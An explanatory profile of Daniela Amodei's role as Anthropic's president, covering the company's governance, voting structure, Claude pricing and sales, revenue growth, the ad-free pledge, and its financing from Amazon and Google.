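# Daniela Amodei and the commercial growth of Anthropic

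## What Daniela Amodei does at Anthropic

Daniela Amodei is the president of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, and chairs its board of directors. She is one of its seven founders and the only woman among them. In December 2020 she left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, with her older brother Dario and five colleagues. The seven started Anthropic in 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. They made it a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, after what Cox (2026), in *Dispatch from Anthropic*, described as the largest initial public offering ever.

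As president of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei runs the company from day to day. The role varies among American companies, where a president can be the chief executive's deputy, the head of sales or the heir apparent. Her career before 2021 partly explains why the founders gave her this responsibility at Anthropic.

### Recruiter, risk manager, head of safety

Daniela Amodei graduated in 2009 with a degree in English literature. She worked in international development and global health, then on a congressional campaign in Pennsylvania, and then in a congressman's office in Washington. In 2013 she joined Stripe, a payments company that then had about 40 employees. According to Cox, she started as a technical recruiter and later managed a risk programme. She stayed for almost six years, during which Stripe grew from a start-up into a large company.

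Daniela Amodei got into AI through Stripe. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had left to help found OpenAI, and around 2018 he invited her to join. Dario was already there and rose to vice president of research. Daniela worked in research operations, safety and policy, and her last role there was vice president of safety and policy.

She has never presented herself as a technical person. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, she called herself a generalist and "a career manager", and said that she certainly could not have trained OpenAI's language models GPT-2 or GPT-3. She brought management experience. She said that she and Dario had between them managed all five of the other founders at OpenAI, and she thought that most of the five had at some point reported to both siblings. The founders therefore already had a chain of command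 in 2021, with her near the top.

### How she and Dario divide the work

Daniela Amodei looks after Anthropic's daily operations and the business of selling Claude, while Dario decides on the company's vision and strategy and directs its research and policy work, according to Hinchliffe (2025) in *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei*, a Fortune newsletter from December. Almost a year later, in the week of the share listing, *They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird*, a Wall Street Journal profile of the pair by Jin, Zeff and Hagey (2026), called her the keeper of the company's culture. According to a detailed Chinese summary of the profile, 凤凰网科技's *从拒绝马斯克到掌管Anthropic，这对兄妹的故事比AI更离奇* (2026), she manages the whole executive team, while Dario has one direct report, his chief of staff.

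Both siblings confirmed the outline on camera in June 2026, when Chang interviewed them for Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). In the transcript, which also circulates as Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Chang tells them that Daniela runs operations, the leadership team reports to her, and nobody reports to Dario. Dario calls this "incredibly freeing". The account differs slightly from the one in November, which had a chief of staff reporting to him, but either arrangement is unusual. A chief executive normally has at least half a dozen senior people reporting to him, including the president. Taken literally, the Journal's version would mean that Daniela does not report to her brother either, which would leave the board that she chairs as the only body above her. That may be reading too much into an organisation chart, since siblings who have argued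 since childhood probably do not need a formal reporting line.

Dario spends part of the time this frees on persuasion. He told Chang that every two weeks he talks to the whole company for an hour about whatever is on his mind. On a podcast in July 2026, Daniela told the biographer Walter Isaacson roughly that Dario makes the company ambitious and she makes it succeed. According to 凤凰网科技, she added that the strategy would be hard to carry out without her, and that without him Anthropic might still be a successful business but would not necessarily change the world.

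These accounts agree, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them rely on what the siblings tell journalists. None includes a description of the arrangement by a former executive who worked under them.

In the fall of 2024, Daniela Amodei was worried about how fast Anthropic was hiring. She gathered the entire staff in a 16-acre garden near the Santa Cruz mountains, where they set up ten-foot bookshelves on the grass, played games and made friendship bracelets. Her message, according to Jin and colleagues, was "Keep Anthropic weird", which became an unofficial motto. A year later she told Fortune that she had probably been the leader "most skeptical and scared of the rate at which we're growing", and that it had continually surprised her that the company had held together. Anthropic has since reported that, in the year to September 2026, only 1% of its staff left when the company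 wanted to keep them. That figure is consistent with a culture that makes people want to stay, though a steep rise in the value of employees' shares would have kept many of them anyway.

A second example, perhaps closer to her ordinary week, is the performance reviews that Anthropic's managers write. Many of the people she reviews have reported to her for three or four years. She told the Stanford audience that she uploads material on them to Claude and looks for patterns she has missed, such as a problem that she and a colleague have discussed for years without resolving. She does the same with her staff's feedback about her, and sometimes learns that she has not improved since the previous year. She also meets customers in person. She said that chief executives who come to talk about Claude tend to ask, towards the end of the meeting, what their daughter should study.

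### What she can decide, and with whom

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Daniela Amodei as president, chairperson of the board, and one of the seven initial members of a company called the Founder LLC. Anthropic filed the document with the US securities regulator on October 26, a step required before it could sell shares to the public. Each position gives her a different kind of formal power, and only the presidency lets her act much on her own.

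As a director, she has the same public benefit duty as the rest of the board. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must balance that purpose against other interests, without fixed weights, so they can turn down a profitable course but are seldom obliged to. At Stanford she said that the founders had taken a while to find a legal form for what they wanted, a commercial company that would still do things "the right way".

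Anthropic has an unusual voting structure. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything shareholders vote on. The public's shares can therefore never carry more than 49.9% of those votes, however many the company issues. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes.

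Suppose investors proposed a resolution asking Anthropic to carry advertising in Claude. The seven members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of them are enough, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If four founders oppose the advertising, the resolution fails by 50.1 to 49.9 even when every other vote is in favour.

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The ordinary shareholders then decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour the advertising, 60% of the founders' 50.1% goes the same way, and the resolution passes with 60% overall.

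Daniela has one of the seven votes in the Founder LLC. She and Dario together have two, and need two more for a majority. She also owns about 240 million Class A shares, as each founder does, but those are included in the 49.9%. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member of the Founder LLC and does not vote in it.

The same 50.1% decides who fills some of the seats on the board, but not most of them. The right to elect and remove a majority of the directors belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. When the company filed its S-1 there were four trustees and one empty place:

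- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees have no vote on other shareholder business and no authority over strategy or daily management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were shares of one vote. The trustees choose most of the directors, the founders normally choose the rest, the directors supervise management, and management decides how to build, price and sell Claude.

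In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, shortly before the listing. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela, holders of preferred stock had elected one director, and the other four seats belonged to the Trust. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement in April that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. By October one of the Trust's seats was empty, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors. Under the rules then in force, Dario, as chief executive, would break a tied vote, although Daniela chaired the board.

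Daniela Amodei cannot decide a shareholder vote or a board vote alone. She can act alone only as an executive, running the leadership team and the company's operations within the limits set by the board and her brother. With three other founders, she can decide a shareholder resolution or help keep herself and Dario on the board, but she cannot choose or remove the Trust's directors. Boards ordinarily appoint and dismiss a company's officers, so a majority of directors she had no part in electing could in principle remove her as president.

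That check is weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will really run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Employees have their own share class, which votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like people picked for good corporate governance rather than for knowledge of AI safety, which seems fair for at least three of the four. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies, including Anthropic, that have ever set a guardian of the mission above the investors in a for-profit business. One of the other two failed spectacularly, and the other has already had one major crisis.

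The founders' vote has no end date, but it lapses if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members controls it, so fewer founders are needed for a majority as members leave. If the membership fell to three and included both Amodeis, the two would control the 50.1% by themselves. Nothing suggests that this is close, since all seven were still at the company in 2026, but it is the only way the siblings could come to outvote everyone else.

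### Whose decision was it?

Outsiders have to rely on her titles, her interviews and the company's filings, which don't show who made a particular commercial decision. Anthropic rarely says who made a choice about products or customers. When she explained at Stanford why Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model that it considered too useful to hackers for general release, she spoke throughout of what "we" were not yet confident about. She called keeping advertising out of Claude "our decision". She also answered in the plural when Chang asked why the company had bet on business customers.

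Journalists are less careful about giving credit. Jin and colleagues write that Daniela "pulled off" the public offering, and Hinchliffe treats the growth of the business as her work. Both may well be right, since the offering and the sales effort fall within the part of the company she runs. But that is an inference from her job description, which would be the same whether she made every large commercial decision herself or mostly approved her deputies' proposals. The staff gathering and the performance reviews can be traced to her because somebody described her doing them. That kind of evidence is hardly ever made public for a price, a discount or a contract with a cloud company.

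## How Claude is launched and sold

Anthropic charges for most of what it sells by the amount of text Claude reads and writes, measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word each. In the first nine months of 2026, pay-per-use sales brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

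### What customers pay for

Developers who build Claude into their own software pay by the token. In the fall of 2026, Opus 5.5, a model for complex professional work, cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Sonnet 5.5, a faster model, cost half as much as Opus. Fable 5.1, for long and demanding projects, cost two and a half times as much as Opus.

If a coding agent reads 3 million tokens of a company's software while looking for a bug and writes 200,000 tokens, the job costs $16 on Opus 5.5, with $12 for reading and $4 for writing. A person who asks one short question uses perhaps two thousand tokens, which cost a few cents. Anthropic's revenue can therefore multiply without new customers if existing ones give Claude longer jobs.

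Individuals mostly subscribe, for $20 a month or, if they use Claude heavily, $100 or $200. Small teams pay from $20 per person. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, which combine a subscription with charges for usage. The self-service version costs $20 a month for each employee, with a minimum of 20 employees, plus all their usage at the rates developers pay.

Businesses can also buy Claude through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic books these sales gross, meaning it counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. This makes its revenue look larger than if it counted only what it keeps.

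A small number of large customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September 2026, and about 250 of them had spent more than $10 million. Sacra says the 11,900 supplied 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

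### Why Claude carries no advertisements

Anthropic's founders at first had no idea how they would make money, Dario told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. In a January 2026 podcast interview with the investment firm Sixth Street, *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, Daniela explained why the company chose to sell to businesses. She said Claude was especially good at writing code, and that banks, hospitals and law firms all employ people who write code. She also thought the company was suited to working with businesses because it cared about partnership and had practice working closely with customers.

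On February 4, 2026, Anthropic turned its refusal to sell advertising into a public campaign. It pledged to keep Claude ad-free and unveiled a Super Bowl commercial making fun of chatbots that carry ads. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) treated the pledge and the commercial as the serious and popular halves of one message. In the commercial, a man asks a therapist, who represents an AI, how to communicate better with his mother. The therapist gives sensible advice, then recommends a dating site for meeting older women.

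Daniela Amodei presented the commercial on ABC News. In *Anthropic president talks debut Super Bowl ad, future of AI* (Dunn and McCarthy, 2026), she said that people sometimes upload private or confidential information to an AI tool, and that advertising "just didn't feel like the respectful way to treat our users' data". She also said the commercial was not about any other company, which is hard to believe because OpenAI had recently announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

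Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the commercial was funny but that OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way it depicted. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported that Altman also called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people. His objection to the depiction has some merit, since he was ruling out advertisements inside the answers.

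Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the post that accompanied the commercial, makes a better argument, which applies to advertisements beside the conversation as well as those inside it. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer and come back more often, but the most useful answer may be a short one that ends the conversation. The post gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without advertisers would look into stress, surroundings and habits, while one with advertisers would have a reason to look for something to sell.

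This is closer to Dario's reasoning than to Daniela's. He told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive. Daniela talked on ABC about privacy and respect.

Anthropic gave up less by pledging not to run ads than OpenAI would have. Advertising needs a huge audience that doesn't pay, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, while news reports in late 2025 put Claude's users in the tens of millions. Anthropic can also change the policy, though it promised in the post to be open about its reasons if it ever revisits it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, October 2026) found no advertising business in the S-1.

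### The launches

Anthropic released the first Claude model to businesses and developers in March 2023, and opened a public website with Claude 2 that July. In 2024 it added the Team plan, then the enterprise plan, and made Claude available in Europe, Canada and Brazil. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*, a short profile from that period, lists the enterprise plan and the three regional launches among the events of her year, but does not describe her role in any of them.

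Claude Code, which appeared in February 2025, changed the business far more. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Claude reads the code, edits the files and runs the tests. Within six months of its public launch, customers were paying for it at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by February 2026 the rate was more than $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

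Mike Krieger, then chief product officer, told Kahn that Anthropic makes a specialised product only if it helps solve a general problem in AI or speeds up progress towards more powerful systems. By his account, Claude Code met the second condition because a model that writes code might help write its successors.

Daniela Amodei's documented role in launching and selling Claude concerns pricing. In June 2025 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, angered its users by raising prices, which it blamed partly on what it paid Anthropic. Around the same time, Anthropic reduced the number of requests its own subscribers could make. Amodei conceded to Kahn that Anthropic had communicated its price changes badly. She compared AI pricing to "an acid trip" and said that Anthropic's competitors were still working out what to charge too. She added that customers with simple tasks could use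 the cheaper Haiku models, since they "might not need the Ferrari".

In January 2026, Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, was a big step up. She said some developers ran Claude Code the whole time they worked. Claude could also open, move and rearrange files on a user's computer, which she said had not been possible in December.

The models that followed had a mixed reception. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that Fable, the more powerful line, had problems over how long Anthropic kept customers' data. By the fall, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had replaced the older models. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, with the ordinary Claude chat.

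### Developers, and competing with them

On May 6, 2026, Daniela and Dario spoke at Code with Claude, Anthropic's developer conference. "In many ways developers are the most important users of Claude", she said, according to CEOInterviews' transcript, *Daniela Amodei on developer ecosystem*. Her reasons were that most of Anthropic's own staff are developers and that developers give honest feedback, which is hard to get.

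Later in the conversation, Amodei said Anthropic kept "bothering" developers because it wanted them to get the most out of Claude. In CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on product strategy*, she describes this as standing up for customers, some of whom build "their whole business" on what the models can do.

Some of those customers have since had reason to worry. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, according to a November Forbes report cited by Sacra. Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, has built its own model on top of an open Chinese one. Her statement may be sincere, but a supplier that also sells finished products will sometimes take business from its customers, and Anthropic launched more such products in 2026 than before.

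### Building a sales force

In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Paul Smith, who had spent 30 years building sales organisations at companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, would become its first chief commercial officer later that year. Daniela Amodei said that the company had focused from the beginning on AI "that businesses can trust and deploy at scale", and that Smith's experience would strengthen the commercial organisation (Anthropic, 2025). Kate Jensen, who had been running sales and partnerships, became head of the Americas.

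Anthropic was hiring what Kahn called "an army" of salespeople, support engineers and marketers. It had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, about 2,300 two years later and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, though many of them do research. It already had offices in London, Dublin and Zurich, and in the last months of 2025 it opened offices in Paris and Tokyo and announced others in Munich, Seoul and Bengaluru.

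The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant also help Anthropic sell Claude to their clients, and both have adopted it for their own staff. More than 470,000 people at Deloitte have access. In 2026 Anthropic set aside an initial $100 million to train and support such partners.

### What the growth figures measure

Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by late 2025, up from under 1,000 about two years earlier. A start-up that spends $50 counts the same as a bank that spends $50 million, so the figure shows how widely businesses have adopted Claude but not how much revenue Claude brings in.

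Anthropic took in only $41 million in 2023. Its revenue rose to $386 million the next year and reached $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that growth will not continue at comparable rates.

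Growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from an amended version of the filing. The quarterly figures look like this:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
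| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The quarterly rate of 47% was still about the same as at the end of 2025, and would more than quadruple revenue if it continued for a year. Growth in the first half of 2026 had been unusually fast. Lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but they explain only a little of the slowdown, since growth without them would have been about 52%.

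Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. The measure leaves out new customers and counts those who have left as spending nothing. If retention was at that level throughout the third quarter, customers from a year earlier accounted for nearly three-quarters of that quarter's revenue, though the exact share depends on how Anthropic calculates the measure.

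Before the S-1, outsiders had to rely mostly on run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. It was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May, according to Anthropic announcements collected by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscription sales by 12, and adds the two, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters Breakingviews in a description that Willison reposted.

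The $9 billion figure can mislead because it annualizes sales from the last weeks of 2025, after they had risen steeply. Anthropic's revenue for the whole year was only $4.6 billion, about half as much. The figure was also far too low as a forecast, since Anthropic earned $33 billion in the next nine months.

### How much of the growth is hers

The timing suggests that the models contributed more to this growth than the sales force did. Revenue rose about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, and for most of that time Anthropic had no chief commercial officer and few offices abroad. The steepest growth, in the first half of 2026, came after both Smith's arrival and the release of Opus 4.5, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

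The third quarter is more informative because growth fell by two-thirds even though Anthropic had more salespeople than ever. Mowshowitz attributes this to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Customers also cite model quality as a reason for choosing Claude. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for a product that builds working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive", and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office tasks after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations.

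Demand for coding accounts for much of the rest. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of growth. Claude Code itself made up only about 18% of run-rate revenue in February 2026, but companies such as Cursor were also buying Claude by the token for their own coding tools. Amazon's sales force helped too. Kahn found that the partnership with Amazon had strengthened Anthropic's relationship with many customers, who could use Claude with data they already kept in Amazon's cloud.

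Daniela Amodei gives a similar account. When Sixth Street's interviewer asked what kind of companies were choosing Claude, she began with its capabilities and said that Anthropic had arguably had the strongest models for most of the past several years. She mentioned the company's skill at working with businesses only at the end.

That skill probably matters most with the largest customers. At the end of September 2026, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of Claude that Anthropic had not yet supplied, up from $10.8 billion in June. Large companies sign contracts like these, usually after long talks about security, data and price. The people who conduct those talks for Anthropic work in the part of the company that Daniela Amodei runs.

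## Amazon, Google and the money behind Anthropic

Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own cloud customers, rent Anthropic many of the chips that run Claude, and together own 28% of the company. They also sell AI models that compete with Claude, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

### How the money goes round

Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google work in much the same way. Amazon gives Anthropic money in exchange for shares or convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Anthropic promises to spend a much larger sum over several years on Amazon's chips and data centres, which it needs to train Claude and to answer customers. Amazon also offers Claude to its existing cloud customers, bills them, and passes the money to Anthropic after taking a fee. As Claude sells, Anthropic becomes more valuable, and so does Amazon's stake.

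Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. A supplier that funds its customer's purchases can make both businesses look healthier than they are. That effect seems limited here, because Anthropic has to find at least $92 billion elsewhere, mostly from people who pay for Claude.

Amazon reported that its private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, with Anthropic providing most of the increase, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic's rising value had nearly the opposite effect on its own accounts. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, including a non-cash loss of $72.4 billion from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments,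 which represented a larger claim on the company as its value rose.

### What Amazon and Google have paid

Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced the companies' first deal on September 25, 2023, under which Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Amazon invested only $1.25 billion of that immediately, according to the Inquirer's *Amazon steps up AI race with up to $4-B deal*. By the end of 2025, it had invested $8 billion through convertible notes. In April 2026, it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more.

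Reports put Amazon's total investment in Anthropic at either $13 billion or $18 billion, depending on the date of the count. Amazon's $8 billion of notes and the $5 billion it paid in April make $13 billion. It then put another $5 billion into Anthropic's next funding round before the end of June, bringing the total to $18 billion, according to the breakdown in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That last payment came out of the $20 billion offer, leaving $15 billion.

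Amazon described the conditions on this money only as "certain commercial milestones". Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found more specific terms in Amazon's quarterly report. The money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the facility expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029.

Google had invested before Amazon, paying $300 million earlier in 2023 for roughly a tenth of the company. It later added $2 billion, and its total had passed $3 billion before April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026). The $40 billion in that headline consisted of $10 billion in immediate cash and $30 billion that Google would invest if Anthropic met performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts published with the S-1 allow Google to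 tie the $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the targets.

By the time of the listing, Google had paid in about $23 billion. Payments up to April account for a little over $13 billion of that. The rest probably came out of the conditional $30 billion, because in October Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the potential financing from Google at only $20 billion. Google then bought $10 billion of shares at the offering price, under an agreement that reduces the funding still available. If the earlier payments did come out of the conditional funding, about $10 billion of the original $40 billion remained conditional after the listing.

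| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before April 2026 | $8 billion | Over $3 billion |
| Paid from April 2026 until the listing | $10 billion | About $20 billion |
| Paid at the listing | None | $10 billion |
| Total paid | $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Still conditional | Up to $15 billion | About $10 billion (inferred) |

Both April deals valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had already offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic presumably accepted the lower price because Amazon and Google were providing chips as well as cash.

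Amazon earned its highest return on its earliest investment. Its notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so each dollar Amazon lent at the lower conversion price became about $40 of stock.

### Shares without votes

Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, but they have the same claim on dividends and on the company's value as Class A shares. They generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold 100 million shares to pension funds, the funds would gain 100 million votes.

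According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic projected shortly before the offering that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. The final figures were 14.6% and 13.4%. Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares at $83 each, instead of the 135 million it would have bought at the assumed price of $74. The offering had also grown, which diluted both stakes slightly.

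Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and would own 23.6% if it converted all its remaining notes into shares. According to Lichtenberg, it can convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Some reports describe this cap as a limit on Amazon's whole stake, but Amazon already owns more than that. Amazon could have waived the cap for the offering, though it chose not to, so the cap gives Anthropic little protection against a larger Amazon holding later. Google has a firmer limit of 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*.

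### Selling through the clouds

A bank that keeps its data with Amazon can use Claude through its existing account, without a new contract or separate bill. By April 2026, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Amazon's cloud. Google and Microsoft sell Claude in a similar way, and at the time Anthropic described it as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

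The cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they supplied 48%, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion. The figure for the first nine months was 44%, which implies that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter as direct sales grew faster than marketplace sales.

This route is expensive. Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Marketplace sales were roughly $7.3 billion higher than a year earlier. If the two figures cover the same period and the same partners, the cloud companies kept more than a third of the additional revenue. That share is high for a sales commission, so the fees may also pay for other things.

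Anthropic says in its prospectus for investors that these sales arrangements also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google therefore has some knowledge of what its cloud customers pay for Claude when it tries to sell them Gemini.

### Who speaks for the deals

Daniela Amodei rarely appears in the public announcements of these deals. The 2023 Amazon announcement contains no quotes, and Dario gave the accompanying interview with the head of Amazon's cloud division. In April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic both quoted Dario and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, commented for the company when it agreed in October 2025 to use up to one million TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic and Google Deepen Partnership in Massive AI Compute Deal*.

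She is connected to the deals through her position. Rao presumably reports to her, marketplace sales belong to her side of the company, and the board she chairs would normally approve contracts of this size. None of this shows whether she negotiated the terms.

### Doing more with less

In a CNBC interview on January 3, 2026, Daniela Amodei discussed how much computing Anthropic should buy. She said the company had always aimed to be "as judicious with the resources that we have" as the business allowed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* contrasted this with OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments. She also said Anthropic had always had a fraction of what its competitors had.

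She argues that capability per dollar of computing matters more than the largest budget, a view usually shortened to "do more with less". She did not deny that models improve with more computing, according to Chang and Hsiao in *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race*. But she thought there were other ways to make progress, and Anthropic was focusing on better algorithms and training data. She expected companies with sustainable economics to lead in the long term.

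Anthropic's results in the second quarter of 2026 give her some support. It spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion, a little over two dollars for each dollar spent. But the ratio is based on revenue, so a company could improve it by raising prices. Showing that Anthropic was more efficient than its rivals would also require the same figures for them.

Dario's account, about six weeks after the interview, sounds rather different. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic's purchases of computing were comparable with those of "the biggest players in the game". He acknowledged that it spent less than some competitors and accepted the risk of being unable to serve all the demand for AI. The siblings' accounts may differ because Daniela was describing the company's history and Dario its current purchases.

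By November, the amended filing had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported in her article on the third quarter. This figure uses a different measure from the $265.6 billion of fixed commitments that Anthropic had on June 30. Anthropic also made some of its biggest contracts after June 30. Around the end of September, for example, it began signing leases for its own data centre capacity, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Between May and October, it also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX.

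At the third quarter's rate of sales, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in the $895 billion in commitments. That total is nearly two-thirds of the OpenAI figure that made Anthropic seem frugal by comparison in January. The commitments don't refute Daniela Amodei's point about efficiency, since a company can spend heavily and still use its money well, but "a fraction of what our competitors have" is now a weak description of Anthropic's planned spending.

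Anthropic's caution in buying computing capacity also had drawbacks. In April, the company admitted that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable at busy hours for subscribers and free users. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's report on the amended filing. It would probably have needed less capacity at short notice if it had bought more in advance.

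### Why Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic confidentially filed for a public offering on June 1, 2026. Three days later, Daniela Amodei explained the reasoning at a Bloomberg conference. She said that training models and running them for customers has "a really big upfront cost", so leading AI companies would need access to capital, and that the public market was "very well suited to that". She declined to comment on whether Anthropic was racing to list before its rivals, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026).

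On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the offering raised $81.3 billion. A private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering, raised another $26 billion from seven of Anthropic's suppliers, nearly a quarter of the combined total. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took the rest.

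Anthropic was not short of cash at the time. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. Daniela's explanation makes more sense if she was talking about future bills. On the day trading began, Dario said that $900 billion of commitments looked less enormous when compared with the company's cash and annual revenue. He added that Anthropic estimates its future needs conservatively, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026).

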